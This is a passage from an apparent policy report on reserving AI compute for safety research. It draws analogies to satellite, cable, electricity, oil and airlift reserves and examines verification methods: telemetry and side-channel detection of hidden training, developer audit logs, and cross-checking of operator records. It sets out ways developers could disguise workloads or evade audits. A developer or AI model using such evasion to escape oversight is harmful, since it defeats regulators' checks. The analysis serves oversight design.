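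By 2004, all three satellite companies then operating had told the FCC that they had set aside at least 4% of their channels. They must keep a public record of how many channels they have, who uses the reserved ones and at what price, and whom they turned away and why. If cloud companies kept a similar record, a university that was refused computing capacity could use it to challenge the refusal.

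### Cable television: channels that few programmers leased

Cable operators must set aside a larger share of their capacity than satellite companies must, but few programmers have leased the channels. The U.S. Code's *Cable channels for commercial use*, which dates from 1984, exempts systems with fewer than 36 channels. Systems with 36 to 54 channels must offer 10% of them to programmers unaffiliated with the operator, and larger systems must offer 15%. On systems with up to 100 channels, the percentage applies only to channels that other laws don't already reserve. A system with 60 channels, none reserved by other laws, would have to offer nine.

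The operator sets the price, but since 1992 the FCC has had to set a maximum. By law, the price must be high enough that the lease won't harm the operator's finances or growth. If the operator refuses or asks too much, the programmer can sue. But the court presumes that the operator's terms are reasonable unless the programmer proves otherwise with "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard. The statute lets a programmer petition the FCC only if a court has already found that the operator broke the leasing rules.

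Educational programmers on satellite pay much less. They pay at most half the direct cost of providing the channel, excluding overheads and the revenue a commercial channel would have brought in. If a channel costs $100,000 a year to transmit and a commercial programmer would pay $1 million for it, an educational programmer would pay at most $50,000.

The FCC revised the maximum rates for leased access to cable channels in 1997 and again in 2008, but the 2008 revision never took effect, according to CommLawBlog's *FCC Revises Cable TV Leased Access Rate Formula* (2020). In 2019, the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, compared leased access to Betamax and New Coke, two commercial failures of the 1980s, according to Broadband Technology Report's *FCC leased access rules updated but questions remain*. The FCC (2020) then adopted another formula, based on the package of channels in which the programme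 appears.

The FCC dropped the requirement that cable operators lease channels part-time. One reason it gave was that programmers could by then reach viewers online, which made cable channels less important to them, according to Next TV's *FCC Casts Doubt on Constitutionality of Leased Access*. The commission's 2020 order said that changes in the market cast "substantial doubt" on whether mandatory leasing was constitutional, as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020). It kept the remaining leasing rules only because Congress had required them.

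High prices and weak remedies probably explain some of the low demand for cable's reserved channels. Comparing cable with satellite doesn't isolate their effect, though, because satellite companies could fill part of their reserve by counting educational channels they already carried, without finding new programmers.

Both laws let a cable operator use reserved channels itself until a qualified programmer claims them. This avoids waste, but it also gives the operator a reason to make leasing unattractive, because it loses nothing when no programmer comes. A cloud company with the same right could rent its reserve to other customers until researchers applied. A regulator would need to set the price of the reserved capacity and a deadline for handing it over, and the temporary customers would have to accept the risk of interruption.

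### Electricity: binding the buyer

Electricity regulators in much of the United States require the companies that supply customers to secure enough generating capacity in advance, a policy called resource adequacy. The rules vary by region. California adopted its version after the shortages and blackouts of 2000 and 2001. Each supplier there must show that it has enough capacity to cover its customers' expected peak demand plus a safety margin, which was 15% for many years.

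Suppose an electricity supplier expects its customers to need 1,000 megawatts at the peak. With a 15% margin, it must have 1,150 megawatts available. It can own power stations with 400 megawatts of capacity and rent the other 750. If it sells its power stations and rents their output instead, it still needs 1,150. If a tenth of its demand moves to a competitor, its requirement falls by 115 megawatts and the competitor's rises by the same amount.

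The duty on electricity suppliers to reserve generating capacity is the closest working parallel to a duty on developers that counts all the compute they use. A supplier cannot reduce its duty by renting power stations instead of owning them, because the duty depends on its customers' demand. The supplier can choose which power stations to use.

California's system for reserving electricity capacity relies on records from both sides of each contract. Electricity suppliers list the capacity they have secured, the companies selling it file their own lists, and the state's grid operator compares the two. If a power station can provide 100 megawatts and its owner sells 60 to each of two suppliers, the operator can see from the lists that the owner has sold 20 too many. The regulator determines how much capacity each power station can count, and can fine a supplier that doesn't secure enough.

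To compare developers' and cloud companies' records in the same way, a regulator would first need a reliable list of data centres and their chips. This is easier for electricity regulators because every large power station has to connect to the grid, where the grid operator can measure its output.

California's rules failed in August 2020, when rolling blackouts during a heatwave left hundreds of thousands of customers without power. The grid operator and state agencies found that the capacity targets hadn't kept up with the growth of solar power. Suppliers had secured capacity for the hour of highest demand, but the worst shortage came in the early evening, when the sun was setting and people were still running their air conditioning. California now requires suppliers to secure enough capacity for every hour of each month's most demanding day. A compute quota measured as a monthly total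 could fail similarly if most of the reserved hours were available only when researchers didn't need them.

Resource adequacy rules also encourage investment, because power station owners can sell capacity contracts before they build. By contrast, a compute reserve would mostly divide up chips that already have buyers.

### Oil: binding governments

European oil rules put the duty on governments, so they do not at first have to choose between owners and users. Under a 2009 directive, each EU country must keep enough oil for 90 days of average net imports or 61 days of average consumption. EU Monitor's *Directive 2009/119* explains that the larger amount applies. A country that uses 100 barrels a day and imports all of them must hold 9,000 barrels. If it produces 60 and imports 40, the import test gives 3,600 barrels and the consumption test gives 6,100, so it must hold 6,100.

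The government can require oil companies to hold the stocks or give the job to a central stockholding entity, which Parltrack describes as a non-profit body that buys, keeps and sells oil in the general interest. A company with a stockholding duty can pay the central entity or another company to hold oil for it, within limits set by the government. A company that takes over another's duty can't pass it on again, and nobody may count the same oil twice. Similar rules would prevent most of the double counting that can arise when cloud capacity passes through several resellers.

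Emergency oil stocks must be readily available in a crisis, and governments must keep an up-to-date register of them. An inspector can measure the oil in a tank, and oil bought last year can still be used today. An unused GPU-hour is lost, so a country can't stockpile computing time for an emergency as it can oil.

The EU also had trouble choosing what to measure. Its earlier rules based the size of oil reserves on consumption, while the International Energy Agency, which coordinates reserves among importing countries, used net imports. The EU cites this difference as one reason for revising its rules. Countries that adopted compute reserves could also use different measures, with one counting the chips inside its borders and another counting the computing capacity its companies used worldwide.

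Small cloud companies could likewise pay a central body to run one large cluster, instead of each holding a few scattered machines.

### Aircraft: paying volunteers

US airlines choose whether to reserve aircraft for the military. Through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, they pledge aircraft by contract and in return can compete for the military's peacetime business. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), the fleet has separate groups for international flights, domestic flights and medical evacuation. The military can therefore ask for the kinds of aircraft it needs, whereas a regulator that set a quota only in H100-equivalents couldn't specify the kinds of computing capacity it needed.

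GAO's *Military Airlift* (1992), a report by Congress's auditing agency, calls the programme relatively inexpensive because the military pays for flights as it uses them, at rates agreed in advance, and does not have to maintain a huge fleet of its own. The pledged aircraft could supply more than 90% of the Air Force's passenger capability and over 30% of its cargo capability. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, they provided 62% of passenger airlift and 27% of cargo airlift, according to GAO's *Military Airlift* (1996).

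The programme has had trouble with testing and incentives. GAO's *Emergency Airlift* (1986) found that the military had tested it too little for anyone to be sure it would work. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2002) reported that many airlines were short of money after the attacks of September 2001, and that Congress worried whether they could still meet their commitments. Peacetime business was supposed to reward airlines for taking part, but GAO found that Boeing 747s had flown 94% of 946 missions in the first ten months of the 2002 fiscal year. More than 40% of recent missions hadn't filled the aircraft. Smaller planes could have carried some of those loads, which would have given more airlines a share of the work.

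The military also competed for work with the airlines that had volunteered to reserve capacity. GAO's *Military Airlift* reports that from 2002 to 2010 the military flew its own aircraft more than it needed to train their crews, so it couldn't know whether it had given the airlines as much work as was feasible. The U.S. Code's *Charter air transportation services* now directs it to make its needs more predictable and to encourage airlines to supply newer aircraft instead of old, fully depreciated ones.

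A government could offer cloud companies a similar bargain, buying some of its everyday computing from those that pledged machines for use during a cyberattack. It would have to pay well while demand for chips is this strong. The arrangement would also need regular drills, because moving a tenant's training run off thousands of chips may take longer than expected the first time.

### Telling one use from another

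Reserves of electricity, oil and aircraft can work without anyone judging what the final user does with them. Electricity regulators don't need to know whether a household is running a refrigerator or a video game. Oil is useful to whoever receives it in a crisis, and the military decides for itself what to put on the aircraft it charters.

To decide what counted as educational, the FCC relied mostly on who provided the programmes. Reserved satellite channels are open to public broadcasters, educational institutions and other noncommercial organisations with an educational mission. A compute reserve for universities could use the same kind of test. The test wouldn't work for safety research inside a frontier developer, because the same company also does capabilities research.

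The FCC let satellite companies count educational channels they already carried towards the reserve. Time Warner, a rival cable company, argued that the reserve should go only to interests not already represented on satellite television. The FCC replied that this would penalise companies that had carried such programmes before they had to. A law reserving AI compute would also have to decide whether existing work counts. Suppose it requires developers to use 5% of their compute for safety research, and one developer already uses 10% while another uses none. If existing work counts, the first developer can cut its safety research in half and still comply. If only new work counts, the first must reach 15% and the second only 5%.

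A register of contracts like California's could show how much computing capacity a developer rents, which would help a regulator check the size of its reserve. The contracts would not show whether the reserved machines were running safety experiments or training the developer's next model.

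## Who can prove that reserved capacity is used as required?

Suppose Anthropic has promised to use a quarter of the chips in Memphis for safety research. SpaceX, which appears to run the building, can tell from its records how many chips Anthropic had and for how long. It can probably work out from the chips' power use whether they were training a model. But it can't tell whether the training was meant to help explain why a model deceives people or to make the next Claude better at coding. Anthropic's researchers know the purpose, but they work for the company whose promise needs checking.

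### What an operator can see

Heim and colleagues found in six interviews with cloud companies that providers already record a good deal about their customers' work. Billing records show which machines a customer had and for how many hours, and would be very hard for the customer to falsify. Providers also monitor power use and the traffic between machines to spot faults, and some record how hard each chip is working. They generally can't inspect a customer's code or data, because they design their services to prevent it.

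Billing records set an upper limit on how much computing a customer can have done. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for a 30-day month has 7.2 million GPU-hours, whether or not it uses them. To estimate actual use, the provider can read counters on the chips or measure their power, which is much higher when a chip is working than when it is idle. Frontier developers usually rent whole machines as bare metal, so the provider may not be able to read the counters, but it can still measure power and network traffic from outside the machines.

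These records are nearly enough to check a reserve for universities, but checking a reserve for safety research also requires some knowledge of the work being done. Large training runs keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little contact with the internet. A model that serves customers produces a different pattern because it responds to requests as they arrive.

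Heim and colleagues cite research in which software told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy. They doubt it would be as accurate in a commercial data centre, because the researchers mostly ran standardised workloads themselves on a few types of hardware. They also think a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Later tests have done better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. None of the readings reveals a customer's code or data. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine models of chip. Accuracy fell when they disguised the training, sometimes by a lot.

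Even at the error rates Rahman and Tajdari report for undisguised workloads, the software would raise many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company checks 10,000 workloads, of which 100 are training runs that customers have declared as something else. The software would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 300 of the other 9,900, so about three out of four flags would be mistakes. Adjusting the software to raise fewer false alarms would make it miss more training runs. It makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason to ask the customer questions than as proof of a breach.

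Rahman and Tajdari also distinguish cheating by a tenant from cheating by an operator. A tenant controls its own software but not the machine underneath, so the provider can trust the machine's readings. An operator controls everything and could alter the readings before a regulator saw them, unless the hardware prevented it. So if the operator carries the duty, the best evidence comes from the company being checked.

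A regulator could get around this by installing its own sensors. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes how an outsider can, without the operator's help, measure the power that a single Nvidia H200 chip draws. From 930 five-second recordings, software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it hadn't encountered. After the researchers added disguised workloads to the software's training data, it caught at least 99% of the hidden training for three of the four disguise methods they tried. A newer paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), uses the same kind of measurement to check what operators declare. The largest machines in the first two tests had eight chips, while Colossus 1 has more than 220,000.

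The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two could look more alike as models do more of their computing after training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers' requests.

For a safety reserve, even a perfect detector would answer the wrong question, because both kinds of research involve both kinds of computing:

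| | Safety research | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Train small models to deceive, then test ways to stop them | Train the next flagship model |
| Inference | Test a finished model for dangerous behaviour | Have a finished model write training data |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things governments can verify now or soon. That seems right for the amount and for a rough split between training and inference, but an operator's measurements can't verify the split between the table's two columns.

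### How verified compute allocation disclosure works

VCAD starts with the developer, which knows what the work is for. Larsen and Dean propose that the developer log every workload, including work for customers. An entry for a customer's request records the account, chip, model, amount of text and whether the exchange is later used in training. When employees use a model internally, the entry links to any research jobs the model started. Without those links, an auditor would have trouble tracing fifty experiments launched by an AI agent back to their project.

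The company then converts the hours to a common unit. Suppose in two weeks it had 20 million hours on H100s and 10 million hours on a newer chip that counts as 2.5 H100s, for a total of 45 million H100-equivalent hours. If the log accounts for 41 million, the other 4 million should be idle time, and an auditor can check that figure against the power the chips used.

The conversion ratio can change the calculated share of computing that goes to each use. If this company used the newer chips for all its capabilities research and nothing else, that research would take 25 million of 45 million hours, or 56%. If each newer chip counted as only 2 H100s, the same work would take 20 million of 40 million hours, or 50%. Larsen and Dean would therefore have companies publish their ratios. A regulator could go further and set the same ratios for everyone.

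The company sorts the logged jobs, estimates its idle capacity and publishes the split. It also publishes its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

The disclosure would also describe a random sample of projects that the company had classified as outside capabilities research. Larsen and Dean suggest about 30, with larger projects more likely to appear. If the company had mislabelled 10% of the compute in that category, the chance that at least one of 30 independent draws landed on a mislabelled project would be:

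1 − (1 − 0.10)³⁰ ≈ 96%

If 2% of projects were mislabelled, the chance of detecting at least one in a single sample would be about 45%, but drawing a new sample every two weeks would soon raise that chance. The calculation assumes that readers would recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which the company would write.

Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move it to financial filings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices those filings in the United States. *SEC Again Puts Disclosures In Focus* (2026), a note by the law firm Bracewell, reports that the SEC's enforcement director promised action against companies whose AI disclosures fall short. But he was concerned with whether investors get accurate information about spending and profits. A company that described a product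 experiment as safety research might mislead the public without misleading investors about anything that affects the share price.

Finally, an independent auditor checks the disclosure. The auditor confirms the split by reading logs and talking to researchers. Ruling out hidden compute is closer to ordinary accounting, since the auditor examines contracts and invoices and visits data centres. Lifland would like the results to be public but doesn't consider this essential, so the auditor could report only to the government.

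### How much the 6% figure can support

Larsen and Dean argue that their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would put companies under pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure, though this figure doesn't come from an actual audit. They published the proposal quickly because they consider the problem urgent, and write that they are "not very confident in any given detail". Lifland has "medium" confidence in the broader case for VCAD.

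How much a 6% error matters depends on the rule and on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it is 6% of a developer's total compute, a developer that reported using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%. For Anthropic, 6% of its compute at the end of 2025 would be about 71,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the compute in Colossus 1. An auditor could still distinguish a company that had cut its capabilities research to 15% from one that had stayed at 66%. But a 5% safety minimum, which the AI Futures Project suggests as a starting point, is smaller than the possible error, so a company could pass the audit without doing any safety research.

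If the margin of error is 6% of the reported number, a reported 15% would mean a true value between about 14% and 16%, which is accurate enough for almost any rule.

The full procedure is still a proposal, though companies and researchers have tried parts of it. Cloud companies meter GPU-hours every day, and the tests with power readings showed that software can often recognise training. AI Futures Project reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had employee-like access to Anthropic's systems. An auditor would need roughly that level of access to examine the logs.

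Anthropic's prospectus comes closest to a published allocation. According to Tom's Hardware, it shows how much of the company's compute spending goes to serving paying customers, but not how the rest divides between training and research. The figures are also in dollars, so they can misrepresent how much compute each use receives. If a developer rents 100 units for research at $2 an hour each on an old contract and another 100 for customers at $4, research accounts for half of its compute but only a third of its spending.

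### Publishing the research instead of classifying it

The sorting step is the weakest part of VCAD, because when a project helps both safety and capabilities, auditors can't tell from the log which of the two the company wanted. The AI Futures Project expects most research to help both, and its publication rule is meant to save auditors from having to decide.

Publication shows that a company did the research, but not how much compute the research needed. A developer that owed 25 units could publish a study that required 5 and keep the other 20 busy with pointless repetitions. Its only gain would be saving its researchers' time, but the public would get a fifth of the research it was supposed to get. The auditor would therefore also need the job records, and the AI Futures Project would give auditors full access to the originals. An operator could confirm the hours on rented machines without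 understanding the research.

Companies that want to avoid publishing their production code might run safety experiments on an older or simpler model. A safeguard that works on that model may fail on the one they sell.

Foreign competitors could also read any research that is published. The AI Futures Project recommends publishing all AI research under an international agreement, where publication would make checking easier for every country. For rules that apply only in the United States, it would require companies to publish only safety research, because American companies would otherwise give away their methods and get nothing in return. It adds that this limit depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway.

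Some safety findings are themselves dangerous, such as a reliable way to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The project's appeals process, in which auditors can let researchers withhold details, could cover these cases. But each appeal requires auditors to judge what the research could be used for, so if researchers appealed often, auditors would again have to classify projects one by one.

### Privacy and hardware that needs less trust

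A log of everything customers ask a model would be a serious privacy risk. Larsen and Dean would keep transcripts only for customers who haven't arranged for the company to delete their data. For the others, the log would record the amount of text but not its content. This protects those customers but makes it harder to check whether "external inference" is really serving outsiders or is being used by a contractor to produce training data.

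Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Checking a reserve by matching records would require regular reports, but these would need to list only the tenant's name, the chips and the hours. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors, because their memories can be wiped after they read confidential material.

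Special hardware could reduce the need to trust either company. Many recent chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can prove certain facts about a computation without revealing the rest. A developer might use this feature to show that it ran a particular safety test, although Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses meters inside chips that would count the chips' activity. These would help more with verifying how many GPU-hours were used than what they were used for.

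Another method would be to record the traffic into and out of a server. In an example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a device logs the text sent to a model and the text it returns. A second cluster then repeats some of the work. If its answers match the logged ones, the server was probably doing the inference its operator declared.

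Complete systems of this kind are at an early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* contains a first high-level design and a request that readers look for weaknesses before anyone tests it in a laboratory. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic rules can work without such hardware, because it doesn't expect American companies to tamper physically with their own data centres. It considers stronger hardware checks necessary for agreements between governments, which have far more resources to cheat.

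### Matching the operator's records with the developer's

Under a shared duty, each company could report what it knows. Operators would report their capacity and which tenants had it. Developers would report all the compute they used, who supplied it and what it was for. An auditor would then compare the two sets of reports.

Suppose a developer owns 40 units of computing capacity and rents 35 from cloud company A and 25 from cloud company B. The law requires it to use 25% of its compute for safety research. It reports only the 40 units it owns, 10 of which it uses for safety research.

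| Where the capacity is | Developer's report | Operators' reports and site inspection | Missing from the developer's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own site | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Cloud company A | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Cloud company B | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 40 | 100 | 60 |

The developer's report alone shows full compliance, since 10 is a quarter of 40. Combined with the other reports, it shows that the developer used only 10% of its compute for safety and owes another 15 units. Neither cloud company could have found this out by itself, because neither knows what the developer reported to the regulator or how much compute the developer rents elsewhere.

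The comparison can also expose smaller lies. If the law excluded idle machines, and the developer reported all 100 units but claimed that 20 of those at B were idle, it would have to reserve only 20 units instead of 25. B's power readings would show whether those machines had been working. If B had its own duty to reserve capacity for universities, the auditor could also check that B and the developer hadn't counted the same machines towards both reserves.

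Some differences would be innocent. B might start billing when it delivers a machine, while the developer starts counting a week later, when its software is running. The two companies might also use different ratios to convert chips. The law would have to specify one starting date and one set of conversion ratios, or auditors would spend much of their time explaining discrepancies that don't matter.

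Several kinds of evasion would still get through:

| What the developer does | What the auditor would find in the reports |
|---|---|
| Labels capabilities research as safety research | Totals that match perfectly |
| Buys training data from a contractor that rents 20 units | The contractor's name, with no link to the developer |
| Rents from a foreign operator that the law doesn't cover | Nothing |
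| Hides machines in a building it owns | Nothing, unless an inspector finds them |
| Rents from its own parent company | Two reports from the same corporate group |

A false label is the hardest of these to deal with because more precise measurements of capacity wouldn't help. The auditor would have to rely on the developer's logs, its published research and employees willing to report abuses. If the law counted a contractor's compute towards the developer's total, the auditor could check the figure against the contractor's rental records.

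Heim and colleagues come closest to proposing this kind of matching. In their scheme, a developer tells its cloud provider how it has used the machines, and the provider checks whether its own data are consistent with that account. Providers would also combine their reports so that a developer couldn't avoid a rule by dividing its work among them. But the scheme was designed for rules on training and deploying models, not for a reserve. Larsen and Dean's audit begins with the developer's logs. Combining the two to enforce a shared reservation duty is an inference, drawn partly from how California compares both sides of electricity contracts.

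### Who would do the auditing

Few organisations could do this work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These groups mainly test what models can do and where the models misbehave. Nobody has settled who should pay them, how much access they should have or whom they should report to. An auditor that depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to accuse that developer of hiding 60 units.

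Employees may also hesitate to reveal mislabelled research. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for violating its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, a system that relies on staff to reveal such research needs to protect them from losing their jobs for doing so.

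On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord in September: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that the companies promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments it lists concern model safety, not the allocation of compute. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave are not among the six, so an auditor checking how much capacity Anthropic or OpenAI rents from them would have to ask for their records separately.
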